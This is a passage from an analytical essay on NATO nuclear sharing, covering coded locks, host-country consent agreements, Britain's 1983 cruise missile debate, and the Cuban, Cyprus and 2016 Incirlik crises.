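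The old objection that codes would cause delay is now much weaker. In 1962, when alert aircraft could leave within 15 minutes, waiting for a code might have been the slowest step. *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture* (Andreasen, Williams and colleagues, 2018) reported that the aircraft needed at least 30 days' notice for the nuclear mission, because air forces were using them so heavily for conventional operations. The notice may have shortened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but even if it is now only a few days, entering a code adds almost nothing. In a foreword to the study, the former officials Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn observe that an enemy would be able to see aircraft, weapons and crews being prepared. A host government would almost certainly notice too, so it would have time to refuse.

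NATO has practised some parts of the sequence more than others. During the Cold War, officials regularly rehearsed the decisions leading up to nuclear use. Between the end of the Cold War and 2018, no exercise at NATO headquarters reached the transfer of weapons from American to NATO command. NATO officials told Simon Lunn, who wrote that chapter of the study, that rehearsing a release would scare the public. But aircrews practise their part every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon.

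### What the locks could not do

The lock gives the Dutch government no veto. The government has no code to withhold, and once the bomb is unlocked, an American crew could deliver it as easily as a Dutch one.

The lock doesn't restrain the American president either, and doing so was not one of Wiesner's four purposes. It strengthens the president's control over his own forces, because an officer who wants to act without him lacks the code. If the president orders an attack, the code comes with the order. The airmen at the vault could refuse to enter it, but they could also have refused to hand over an unlocked bomb. A coded lock on an AI-operated force would likewise not restrain a leader who alone controlled the codes.

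A lock delays anyone who seizes a bomb. Mutinous soldiers who held one for a few hours would probably not get past a modern PAL. A government with weapons engineers and months to work would be a more serious problem, because it might find a way round the lock, or remove the nuclear material, which no code protects, and build another weapon with it. The lock is therefore useful mainly in combination with vaults, alarms, guards and forces that could recover the bomb quickly. Wiesner did not think a lock alone could solve this problem, so he wanted research into weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tampered with them.

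### Substantive and non-substantive sharing

Some scholars call nuclear sharing before the locks "substantive" and sharing after them "non-substantive". By substantive they mean that the ally had operational control and could have used the weapons without US agreement. Betts (2025) similarly distinguishes substantive from symbolic control.

The distinction fits the air bases and missile sites well. Before the locks, an ally there had both kinds of control. It could prevent use by keeping its crews on the ground, and it had a good chance of making use possible by taking the weapon. The lock removed the second ability and left the first. The American power to prevent use no longer depended on a custodian with a pistol, so the American key, once roughly equal to the host's, became the stronger of the two. The change was smaller at the US Army's sites, because warheads for allied rockets and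 howitzers were already in compounds under American guard.

However, the allies kept more power than "non-substantive" suggests. A country that can ground the only aircraft assigned to a mission has real power over that mission, at least until the Americans send their own aircraft.

Coded locks changed how well nuclear sharing addresses two opposite fears that Betts says allies have. Allies fear that the United States will abandon them in a war, so they have reason to want their own nuclear weapons. They also fear that it will drag them into an unnecessary nuclear war, so they have reason to want a veto. Before the locks, nuclear sharing offered some protection against both. It now offers much less against abandonment, because an ally cannot use a bomb that Washington refuses to unlock. The host can still keep its own pilots out of an unwanted war.

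The allies' weak position was useful in negotiations with the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Kristensen and colleagues recount that during the 1966 talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Washington assured Moscow that it would never give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The two governments then drafted the treaty's first two articles together, wording them so that NATO's existing arrangements could continue. Washington's assurance would have meant little while allied aircraft were loaded with unlocked bombs. The locks made it more credible, whether or not Soviet negotiators gave them any weight.

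An American president could still reverse much of the change by sending the codes to Europe early in a crisis. The 1957 arrangement allowed him to delegate wartime authority over the weapons to NATO's supreme commander, who has always been an American officer. If the codes were passed on to the custodians at the bases, an ally would again have to get past only a few Americans to have a usable bomb.

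## Can a host state stop the use of weapons on its soil?

A host state can stop its own forces from using an American weapon, but it would find it much harder to stop American forces. During the Cold War, several hosts tried to compensate by getting written promises from the United States. Some promises required the host's consent, which gave it a formal veto. Others required the United States only to consult the host, and left it free to go ahead over the host's objections. Most of the promises made some allowance for an emergency.

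### Britain's joint decision

In November 1950, President Harry Truman told reporters that there had "always been active consideration" of using the atomic bomb in the Korean War. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington the next week. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Truman promised to consult Britain before using the bomb unless the United States was under attack. He refused to put the promise in writing, and he and his advisers later tried to withdraw it.

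The British won more say over the American bombers based in Britain. In January 1952 Truman and Winston Churchill confirmed that the use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. By 1958 Macmillan wanted to settle how the two governments would make that decision. Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean, chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, worked out a procedure, which became known as the Murphy-Dean agreement. The text is in the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958).

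Under this procedure, the president and the prime minister would speak personally and decide together whether to commit the forces in Britain, which included American strategic bombers, the Thor missiles and some British bombers. Each leader would then authorize his own military to act.

The British worried most about time. In *Launching of Nuclear Reprisal*, the British Embassy in Washington (1958) warned that radar warning might leave as little as forty minutes for the decision. The procedure therefore let commanders get their bombers off the ground, safe from an attack on their bases, before the two leaders had decided. The bombers could fly towards their targets but could not pass a specified line without further orders. The embassy thought special arrangements were necessary only if the Soviet Union had launched a strategic nuclear attack or seemed about to, because there would be time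 for ordinary consultation if the West was considering using its strategic weapons first.

A joint decision requires consent, so Britain formally had a veto. But the reference to circumstances made that veto conditional. The National Security Archive concludes that Washington never accepted a veto over its forces in Britain when it thought it had to retaliate quickly against a sudden attack. The United States also kept the right to withdraw its air force units from Britain and redeploy them. Britain could therefore refuse the use of its bases and still fail to prevent an American strike.

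The promises were weaker away from the bases. When American submarines with Polaris missiles were about to start using Holy Loch in Scotland, Macmillan suggested a joint decision on any launch within 100 miles of British territory. Eisenhower agreed to obtain British consent for launches inside territorial waters, but he promised only to take "every possible step" to consult Britain about launches beyond them.

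The United States planned to store nuclear depth charges in Britain for the Dutch navy's aircraft. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson agreed that releasing them to the Dutch would need a joint decision with the British prime minister. As the host, Britain therefore had a formal veto over weapons that another ally would deliver. The Dutch also had a practical veto because they would fly the mission. The Americans and the British kept their wider understanding secret from the Dutch.

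These were all personal commitments between leaders. The British asked for them again whenever a new president or prime minister took office, and Kennedy, Johnson and Richard Nixon all confirmed them. Evidently the British did not assume that one president's promise would bind the next.

### Italy, Canada and West Germany

Washington kept its understandings with Britain secret partly so that other allies would not ask for the same. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw no point in "whetting the appetite of other NATO countries". Italy and West Germany showed little interest at first. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, both accepted American weapons in the 1950s without asking when or how the United States might use them.

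Italy first argued that, because its own soldiers would operate the Jupiter missiles, their use would be "entirely subject to Italian control" (Rogers, 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation*). That argument did not cover weapons that American units would fire. When the two governments negotiated a general agreement on storing nuclear weapons in Italy, the Italians wanted a written right of consent. The State Department told its embassy not to suggest reusing the missile agreement's wording, and to dissuade the Italians if they suggested it. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, was more flexible. By late September 1961, the American ambassador, Reinhardt, assumed the Italians knew that Norstad was willing to have a "consent for use" agreement.

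Italy got its agreement through an exchange of notes on 13 January 1962, which the US Embassy in Rome sent to Washington with *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements*. The notes promised that the decision to use the weapons would be taken "only in agreement with" both governments, and the passage Majnemer quotes lists no emergencies in which that promise lapses. The two governments would, however, consider the circumstances at the time and their obligations under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, by which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. If Italy had refused after an attack on an ally, it would have had to reconcile its refusal with that commitment.

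Italy had few means of enforcing its right. The Jupiter missiles had an Italian key, but the other American weapons in the country did not. According to the National Security Archive, NATO's supreme commander had the effective power to use the weapons in an emergency, regardless of any formal vetoes the host states held.

In Canada, the opposition leader Lester Pearson promised voters in January 1963 that "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". He became prime minister that year and obtained an agreement requiring both governments to authorize the use of American nuclear weapons stored in Canada. Canadian officers had objected that two keys made sense for offensive weapons but not for these, which would be fired at Soviet bombers already overhead.

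The American and Canadian governments largely met this objection in 1965. Normally the president and the prime minister would consult each other before declaring the highest state of alert or an air defence emergency. Either declaration would allow the commander of NORAD, the joint air defence command, to use the weapons. In "emergency circumstances", such as a Soviet attack on North America or on another NATO member, he could use them without waiting for Canadian approval. Canada therefore gave up its veto in the situation for which it had accepted the weapons. This loss was limited because the weapons could only hit incoming bombers, so they were unlikely to drag Canada into a war it could have avoided.

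During the talks, Canadian officials learned that the US Air Force had moved nuclear weapons to Goose Bay for its own fighters. Washington had earlier claimed to have no immediate plans to do this, and the two governments had no procedure for authorizing the use of these weapons. The discovery made the Canadians more eager to finish the agreement, and Johnson and Pearson approved it on 17 September.

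West Germany got much less, although it had far more at stake. McNamara said in 1964 that the American nuclear weapons on West German soil had more than 5,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In late 1967 the West Germans proposed that the United States need their consent for any "selective", or limited, use of those weapons. In September 1968 Johnson and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger exchanged letters that gave West Germany consultation instead, with a hot line for crises. The letters gave it no say over a general release of nuclear weapons in an all-out war.

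Britain and West Germany each had an understanding with Washington that the other was not supposed to know about. In 1969 the West German defence minister, Helmut Schmidt, told his British counterpart about the West German one, to the Nixon administration's dismay. Because the agreements were secret, they could not reassure the public, though they may have reassured a few ministers and officials.

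### What NATO promised

NATO's own promises began with consultation. In May 1962, its ministers met in Athens and approved guidelines that made consultation depend on the kind of attack. The ministers did not expect to have time to consult after an "unmistakable" Soviet nuclear attack on Western Europe, but they did after a conventional attack or a smaller nuclear one. The United States and Britain also declared that they intended to consult the allies, "if time permits", before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world.

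In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the host country and of the country that would provide or operate the aircraft or missile. This did not give either country a formal veto, and it is unclear how much their views would have swayed a determined president. Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies soon afterwards that "consultation is Presidential business". He welcomed their advice but said the nuclear powers would make the final decision.

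NATO went much further in a February 2022 factsheet, stating that a nuclear mission could go ahead only after "explicit political approval" by the NPG and authorization by the American president and the British prime minister. Because the NPG decides by consensus, this would give every ally except France a formal veto. Read literally, NATO's wording also requires the prime minister's authorization for a Belgian aircraft to drop an American bomb, though NATO probably mentioned the prime minister because Britain has its own nuclear weapons.

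The factsheet was about NATO missions and did not rule out a purely American mission with the same bombs. This gap matters most if the US president wants to act and the allies don't.

| Commitment | What it covered | Consent or consultation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Dean agreement, 1958 | Nuclear forces at bases in Britain | Consent | It depended on circumstances, and the United States could move its units elsewhere |
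| Italian consent agreement, 1962 | American nuclear weapons stored in Italy | Consent | Only the Jupiters had an Italian key |
| Athens guidelines, 1962 | American and British nuclear weapons anywhere | Consultation | It applied only if there was time |
| Canadian agreement, 1963, with the exceptions of 1965 | American nuclear weapons stored in Canada | Consent | NORAD's commander could act without it in an emergency |
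| West German agreement, 1968 | Selective use of weapons based in West Germany | Consultation | It did not cover general release |
| "Special weight", 1968 | Views of hosts and of countries that would deliver the weapons | Consultation | Nobody defined the weight |
| NATO factsheet, 2022 | NATO nuclear missions | Consent of the whole NPG | It did not rule out a purely American mission |

The terms that Belgium, the Netherlands and Türkiye obtained are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those hosts have a formal veto.

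### Ghedi, Aviano and Incirlik

Majnemer, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, examined in 2025 what allies could do if a president ignored these commitments. Allies without bombs on their soil could do little beyond withdrawing their supporting aircraft, which the United States could replace with its own. Hosts could do more, because they may be able to withhold aircraft, crews and airspace.

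Italy's 1962 agreement with the United States refers to American weapons stored in Italy, whichever country's aircraft would carry them. If it is still in force, Italy has the same formal veto over the bombs at Ghedi as over those at Aviano. In practice, its veto is much stronger at Ghedi, where Italian aircraft would deliver the bombs, than at Aviano, where American aircraft would.

Italian pilots would fly the mission from Ghedi, so the Italian government can block it by doing nothing. If ministers disagree or can't be reached, the aircraft stay on the ground. A mission from Aviano, where the crews are American, would go ahead unless the government closed the base or its airspace and was ready to enforce the closure against an ally's armed forces.

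Türkiye's position at Incirlik is between the two, because the American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs and Türkiye could refuse them entry. If they came anyway, Türkiye would face the same choice as Italy at Aviano.

The United States could also try to bypass a refusal at Ghedi, as at Kleine Brogel, by collecting the bombs with its own aircraft. Italy would then have to stop the Americans from using the airfield, and Majnemer thinks it is unclear whether any host would be willing or able to do that. A host's veto is strong when the host only has to refuse to act, but the United States can sometimes create a situation in which the host would have to intervene.

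Hosts might well want to refuse. All of them are now some distance from NATO's front line with Russia, so they may fear escalation more than invasion. Majnemer cites a survey in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike, even though support for nuclear weapons had risen in both countries after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Türkiye has friendlier relations with Russia than most allies and has held up NATO decisions before. In several host countries, parties sceptical of NATO have grown.

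### Britain and the cruise missiles

In the early 1980s British politicians argued in public about whether a written promise was enough. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy new American missiles in Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20. Britain was to receive 160 ground-launched cruise missiles, with the first due at Greenham Common at the end of 1983. American forces would own and operate the missiles, and the prime minister's control would depend on the joint decision formula of 1952. Many members of Parliament wanted a physical second key like the one for Thor.

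In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Cruise Missiles*, David Owen, a former foreign secretary, argued that Macmillan's dual key had won the country's confidence, and that opinion polls showed most people would accept cruise missiles on the same terms if arms control talks failed. Jack Straw asked whether the prime minister could stop the president just before a missile was fired. The defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, replied that the Americans could not use the bases without the prime minister's agreement. Denzil Davies of the Labour Party objected that if Britain really controlled the firing, it had destroyed the reason for having the missiles, which was that the Soviet Union would see them as entirely American.

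The government's main public objection to a second key, besides its satisfaction with the existing arrangements, was cost. On 1 February 1983 Heseltine told Parliament that a second key could cost many hundreds of millions of pounds and would need more than 1,000 British service personnel, according to Hansard (1983), the official record. Three weeks later his ministry put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years, or £6.25 million per missile. This estimate covered the missiles, launchers, spares, and equipment for support and training, but not the personnel (Hansard, 1983).

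These figures were so high because they covered a whole missile force. The government explained that in every earlier dual-key system, the ally had owned and operated the weapon except for its warhead. A lock on an American missile would have cost far less, but it would not have been a dual-key system by the government's definition. It would also have given Britain less control, since without its own crews Britain would have depended on Americans to respect the lock.

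Margaret Thatcher and four senior ministers discussed the matter in secret on 8 March. The minutes, the UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), contain nothing about the £1 billion. The arguments against a second key were about deterrence and diplomacy:

- The missiles were meant to tie the American strategic arsenal to Europe's defence. A missile that needed two keys would deter the Soviet Union less than one that needed a single key.
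- The Americans might conclude that Britain had lost confidence in them. This could harm cooperation on Trident, the submarine missile that Britain was buying from the United States.
- Italy would ask for a key too. West Germany could not accept even an indirect share in controlling missiles that could hit the Soviet Union, and it would take them only if another European country did so on similar terms. A British request might therefore wreck the whole deployment.

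The foreign secretary, Francis Pym, had been giving similar warnings for months. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he told Thatcher in October 1982 that "any hint" of second thoughts could endanger the enterprise.

Someone at the meeting on 8 March also argued that a president was unlikely to break his promise, because if he expected Britain to refuse, he could use plenty of other weapons without asking. This is a good reason to believe that the United States would have respected the British veto, but it also means that the veto would not have prevented a nuclear war. At most, it might have kept British bases out of the first strike.

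The ministers considered cheaper ways to increase Britain's control over the missiles. The prime minister's assent could be sent to the base separately through British channels, and an order to fire would not be valid until it arrived. This would have given Britain something close to a second key without buying the missiles. Heseltine also proposed adding about 200 members of the RAF Regiment to the 220 already due to help guard the missiles, so that up to two-thirds of the guards would be British. The ministers noted that the missiles could not in practice leave the base without the RAF's cooperation. The guards would therefore have given Britain a veto over dispersal, but they would not have been part of the launch crew.

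Dispersal was the hardest point in the talks with Washington. The Americans planned to drive the missiles out of Greenham Common in a crisis and hide them in the countryside. The British wanted a joint decision both before the missiles left the base and before anyone fired them. The Americans regarded dispersal as a way to keep the missiles safe, like sending bombers into the air, and wanted to leave the decision to the military.

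At a meeting on 28 March, the ministers accepted a compromise. The prime minister would normally have to approve dispersal, but NATO's supreme commander could order it on his own authority if the missiles' survival required it. Under a further precaution in the minutes (UK Cabinet, *Nuclear Defence Policy*, 1983), the RAF officer with the missiles would report any dispersal to his commander at once, and the police at the base would tell the Ministry of Defence. London could then try to have the order changed. The ministers did not intend to tell the Americans about these instructions.

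In the week before the West German election of 6 March, Heseltine had told the Commons that the missiles could not leave their bases without the prime minister's agreement. By 8 March ministers were discussing the supreme commander's power to move them in an emergency. One could argue that the prime minister had agreed to such a move in advance, but few of Heseltine's listeners would have understood him that way.

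Thatcher did not completely rule out a second key, and she wanted her negotiators to keep open the possibility that pressure at home might force the government to ask for one. On 12 May, according to Hansard, she told Parliament that nobody would fire or launch a nuclear weapon from British territory without the prime minister's agreement. She clearly promised that British consent would be required, but did not mention American forces that left Britain before attacking. In July, also according to Hansard, a minister refused to say how quickly the two governments could reach a joint decision.

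The government could reasonably object to the cost of a second key, since Britain would have had to buy and man the missiles to repeat the Thor arrangement. But the secret minutes suggest that it would have hesitated to ask for one even if it had been free.

### Credibility and consensus

The British ministers faced what Majnemer calls a trade-off between credibility and consensus. Giving allies real vetoes makes the United States less likely to use a weapon against their wishes, but it also gives an adversary more reason to think NATO will never use the weapon.

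Two of the main reasons allies want a veto are sovereignty and the fear of entrapment, or being dragged into an unnecessary war. On sovereignty, a government may think that it should decide what foreign forces do on its soil, even if it can't imagine ever refusing permission.

The third reason is that hosting the bombs makes a country a target. If the host has no say over their use, an adversary considering a strike to destroy them before they are used has no reason to care what the host wants. A veto might protect the host a little if the adversary knows about it and believes in it. But the adversary might still blame the host for any attack from its territory, and a well-known veto would give the adversary a reason to threaten the host until the host refused to allow the bombs' use.

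Denying allies a veto can also weaken an alliance. Majnemer cites Lauren Sukin's research in South Korea, where people with more faith in American nuclear promises could be more inclined to want a South Korean bomb. Sukin argues that the more people believe these promises, the more they also believe that the United States will use nuclear weapons against South Koreans' wishes. So stronger American guarantees do not always make an ally content to leave the decision to Washington.

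The objections to vetoes are that they cause delay and deadlock and weaken deterrence. Delay was a serious problem in 1958, when the two leaders might have had forty minutes to decide, and it still would be after a surprise attack. It matters much less for the bombs in Europe today because the aircraft that carry them need long preparation, although governments might still fail to agree in that time.

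The risk of deadlock grows with the number of keyholders. Suppose each government has a 98 per cent chance of agreeing to a strike and decides independently. Two governments would both agree about 96 per cent of the time, but thirty, roughly the size of the NPG, would all agree only about 55 per cent of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower because governments influence one another. Allies might press a reluctant government to give way, or one refusal might make it easier for others to refuse. Even so, requiring unanimity weakens credibility far more than giving one host a veto.

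That drawback matters more to some allies than to others. Poland and the Baltic states are closer to Russia and have pushed for American nuclear weapons to stay in Europe. They may care more about whether NATO would use the bombs than about who could stop it. Germany or Belgium may have the opposite priority, so a veto that reassures Belgian voters could alarm the Polish government.

For most of the Cold War, NATO avoided committing itself clearly to either consensus or American authority, and Majnemer observes that both deterrence and cohesion held. This vagueness let allied leaders tell voters that Washington would consult their governments first, while Soviet planners had to allow for the possibility that it wouldn't.

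This is some evidence that an alliance can tolerate an unclear veto, but the allies never had to use the procedures in a war. Vagueness postpones a disagreement until a crisis, when the allies have the least time to settle it. Allies that accept an unclear promise also have to trust the United States to respect their basic interests and keep its word.

Majnemer argues that President Donald Trump has given them reasons to doubt both. Trump has threatened the sovereignty of Canada and Greenland and suggested that American protection should depend on how much an ally spends on defence. Such doubts make a clear veto more attractive to hosts but a written one less valuable, because a president who might ignore his allies' interests might also ignore their vetoes. The problem would be greatest for the hosts of Aviano and Incirlik, whose only remedy for a broken promise would be to confront American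 forces.

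## Did the controls hold when allies quarrelled or governments were attacked?

As far as the public record shows, nobody fired or seized a shared nuclear weapon during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Cyprus crisis of 1974 or the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016. The procedures for joint consent had little to do with this, because neither the United States nor a host was trying to use the weapons. Washington worried that someone might fire or take them without its permission. It relied on its guards and, in the first two crises, on orders to disable or secure the weapons.

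### The Jupiters in October 1962

Before the first Jupiter missile reached Turkey, Henry Owen of the State Department's planning staff warned that the missiles would give the country a lasting "power to start general war" by firing them in haste or error. His memorandum is in a collection the National Security Archive published in 2019. The United States and Turkey signed the agreement for the missiles anyway, on 28 October 1959. Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, later asked McNamara to make sure the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was introducing "the best feasible methods of control".

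On 22 October 1962, the day he told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy worried that if the Soviet Union retaliated against the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, their crews might fire back before he had decided anything. He pressed Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to send new orders. "I've got your point, we'll do it again," Nitze finally said, according to the History News Network. Within an hour, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told NATO's supreme commander to make certain that nobody fired the Jupiters without the president's specific authorization. If anyone tried to during an attack, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable" the weapons.

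This was a big change for the custodians, whose orders in April had let them use their weapons only in self-defence. The Jupiters did not yet have coded locks, so an American trying to stop a determined allied crew would have had to wreck the missile or its launch equipment while surrounded by armed allied soldiers, and he might well have failed.

Kennedy could forbid a launch without the host countries' agreement. Nine months earlier, Italy had obtained a formal veto over the use of American weapons on its soil, but this did not let it override an American refusal to launch.

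The hosts had little more say in the decision to remove the missiles. While Kennedy's advisers were considering a trade with Moscow, they asked Raymond Hare, the American ambassador in Ankara, how the Turks would react, but told him not to approach them. Hare answered on 26 October that they would certainly object and would demand other arms to replace the missiles. The embassy in Rome was far more optimistic about the Italians. On 27 October the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey in "four or five months", which Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls a "hedged promise". They did not discuss the missiles in Italy, but Washington decided to withdraw those too, so that the withdrawal from Turkey would attract less attention.

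Neither host country learned of the deal at the time. McNamara told the Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, that the United States had refused to discuss with the Soviets whether the Jupiters were comparable to the missiles in Cuba. He presented the withdrawal as a favour, since Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace an obsolete and vulnerable missile. Sancar replied that the real problem was "Turkey's confidence in its Ally".

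The hosts could negotiate the terms of the missiles' removal. Both had signed agreements accepting the missiles, and as the Wilson Center puts it, Washington "could not ride roughshod over them". Italy's prime minister agreed in January 1963. Turkey's foreign minister accepted the same month but acknowledged the Turkish military had the "final word", and American officials feared the military would stall. In March the American general Robert Wood spent four days in talks with the Turkish General Staff. The White House reversed planned cuts in military aid, and the US Navy sent a Polaris submarine to Izmir. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April.

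Both hosts also tried to keep a key. An Italian government paper proposed extending the dual-key arrangement to the submarines, possibly with mixed crews, and the Turkish foreign minister wanted "bilateral control" of the new weapon. Washington refused, but offered Italian and Turkish officers a consultative role in choosing targets at the supreme commander's headquarters. The hosts had held a practical veto because they operated the Jupiters, and they lost it when the United States replaced those missiles with a weapon that only Americans operated.

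The National Security Archive reports that the records of Wood's talks and the final exchange of notes with Turkey remain classified. Former prime minister İsmet İnönü told the Turkish parliament in 1970 that his government had learned of the deal in 1963, but it is unclear how the government found out.

### Cyprus, 1974 and 1975

On 15 July 1974 Greece's military junta overthrew the president of Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey both had American nuclear weapons on their soil, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that an incident could start a full-scale war between them. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, reported that Turkey might strike Greek airfields first. Nuclear sharing was designed on the assumption that the weapons' owner and its hosts would face the same enemy, and it had no procedure for a war between two hosts.

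*The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, the Pentagon's official history from the OSD Historical Office, is the main source for what Washington did, but its most important passages are blacked out. When Turkish troops landed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered the American command in Europe to begin an action involving aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. The words identifying what was to be acted on are censored, but the surviving text refers to an action "from" the missiles. This suggests removing something from them, and nuclear warheads are the obvious candidate. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger also assured the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured", according to a British record that the National Security Archive cites. Together, the two sources make it likely, though not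 certain, that Schlesinger's order concerned nuclear weapons.

Schlesinger then halted arms deliveries to both Greece and Turkey after hearing that the Turks were not cooperating fully and that Greece had seized an American merchant ship carrying military supplies for Turkey. Kissinger was furious and told officials to blame "technical delays", because he feared that Congress would make a declared cutoff permanent. Nixon could not settle the argument because Watergate had absorbed him almost completely, and Kissinger was running most of American foreign policy. Whether the United States would have released or withheld its nuclear weapons that week would have depended on which American official was deciding.

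On 21 July Kissinger and Schlesinger debated a further step, the description of which is also blacked out. A remark that the Soviets would regard it as "quite a plum" is still legible. They may have been discussing whether to withdraw the nuclear weapons, but that is a guess. That afternoon, Washington gave Athens and Ankara twelve hours to accept a cease-fire, and both complied. The censors have removed what Washington threatened to do if they refused.

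When Turkey attacked again in August, Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's command structure but stayed in the NPG, where it could still discuss nuclear policy with the other allies. Its forces no longer answered to the NATO commander who would have received the weapons after an American release.

The danger returned in July 1975, when Turkey suspended American operations at several installations because Congress had cut off its military aid. It left Incirlik open for NATO purposes only. On 9 August President Gerald Ford discussed the nuclear weapons with Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Schlesinger wanted to avoid a "nasty incident" by telling the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then getting the weapons out. Brown said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites, while Turkish forces were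 taking over American facilities. He added that the Turks had so far behaved very responsibly.

Brown was also worried about the American guards. An officer in charge of a site who lost contact with the outside had "the discretion to start shooting", and Brown wanted to limit that discretion to cases of an obvious raid. The custodians of 1962 had too little authority to stop an ally, but by 1975 the guards had enough discretion to kill a Turkish soldier who took a wrong turn, during a political quarrel that both governments wanted to contain.

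The locks helped with only part of this. Every American weapon in NATO should have had a lock by then, so neither army could have expected to detonate a bomb soon after seizing it. But a coded lock does not protect a bomb from an air raid, and Turkey could have held locked bombs as a bargaining counter. These risks would explain why Washington wanted the weapons secured or removed despite the locks. The published record does not establish whether the Americans moved the weapons in 1974 or disabled them where they were, or what the Turks refused to do. The event that led to the 1975 White House discussion is still classified.

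### Incirlik, July 2016

American officials had thought about a Turkish coup long before 2016. After the military took power in Ankara in 1960, staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy warned that the leaders of an army coup might seize a poorly protected weapon and threaten their rivals with it. They said General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of Turkey. Norstad denied this and said officers had only reviewed the evacuation plans to check that they were up to date.

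On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. By unofficial estimates, about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs were at Incirlik air base, where some of the plotters were based. A Turkish tanker took off from Incirlik to refuel F-16s that later bombed parliament. The control tower lost power while American warplanes were away on missions over Syria and Iraq, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), which draws on accounts from people at the base. The Turkish base commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, asked the Americans for asylum. They refused, and the Turkish authorities later arrested him and 11 others from the base.

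The Turkish government sealed Incirlik for several hours on Saturday, closed its airspace and cut off outside electricity. American air operations against Islamic State stopped for a time. The base ran on backup generators until the following Friday (WGBH, *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations*, 2017). On Monday General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that the chain of command at the base was working again. At the end of the month Turkish citizens protested outside the base and demanded its closure.

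The bombs were in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, and American forces guarded them within a recently strengthened security perimeter. Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey* takes this description from Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service. It supports the calmer view of that night, because a rebel unit would have had to fight its way through the Americans, open a vault and then get past the lock in the bomb. Woolf's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (2016) also notes that Turkish officials assured the United States that it would keep its access to the base. In a *Washington Post* report quoted in Truthdig's *Turks Briefly Block Access to U.S. Air Base and Nuclear Bombs*, a Pentagon spokesman said that everything the Americans controlled in Turkey was "safe and secure", but he would not discuss the bombs themselves.

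Others thought the coup attempt had exposed a risk not worth running. The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* (2016) reported doubts that a better perimeter could compensate for a volatile location 68 miles from the Syrian border. In their foreword to the 2018 study by Andreasen and colleagues, Moniz and Nunn argued that bringing the bombs home from Europe would "unquestionably" reduce the risks from terrorism and political instability without weakening NATO's nuclear capabilities. The study concluded that recent attacks and instability had undermined earlier assumptions about the weapons' safety, and that NATO should assume terrorists and thieves were interested in them.

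The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. The calmer view is convincing about the risk of a theft within a few hours, since no public evidence suggests that anyone approached the vaults, but less so about a longer breakdown. Reinforcements would have had to enter closed airspace and land at a base that the Turkish government had sealed. If the coup had turned into a civil war, the Americans might have had to hold out for weeks on generator fuel.

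The coup also made it unclear who spoke for the host country. General Van commanded the Turkish side of the base on Friday evening and asked for asylum soon afterwards. If a nuclear mission had needed Turkish permission that night, the Americans could have received conflicting answers from the base commander and Ankara.

It is still unknown whether Washington considered evacuating the bombs. Their number is also uncertain, since researchers still estimated 50 in 2019 but only 20 to 30 in 2023. The United States may have removed some in between, or the earlier estimates may have been too high.

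### Sixty years without a refusal

The examples of a host's practical veto in these episodes concern moving the weapons, not using them. Turkish generals could have delayed the removal of the Jupiters, and they received more military aid for cooperating. In 1974 Turkey did not fully cooperate with what was probably an attempt to secure the bombs. Schlesinger's plan in 1975 depended on the Turkish government accepting his story about a mistake. In 2016 the Americans would have had to defy Turkey to fly the bombs out of Incirlik while the airspace was closed. The United States would face the same difficulty if it tried to get round a host's refusal by collecting the bombs.

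No president has ever ordered the use of a shared weapon, so no host has had to decide whether to refuse. The long record of non-use is therefore evidence only about theft and unauthorized firing, and even there it is weaker than it seems. If the controls fail with probability $p$ in each serious crisis, independently of the others, the chance of getting through $n$ crises without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 63 per cent, the chance of getting through three crises is still about one in twenty, so three successes alone cannot rule out controls that fail more often than they work. Sixty years without a failure is stronger evidence. If the risk were 5 per cent a year, the chance of such a record would also be about one in twenty, so a much higher annual risk is unlikely. But most of those years put no strain on the controls, and governments might have kept a minor failure secret.

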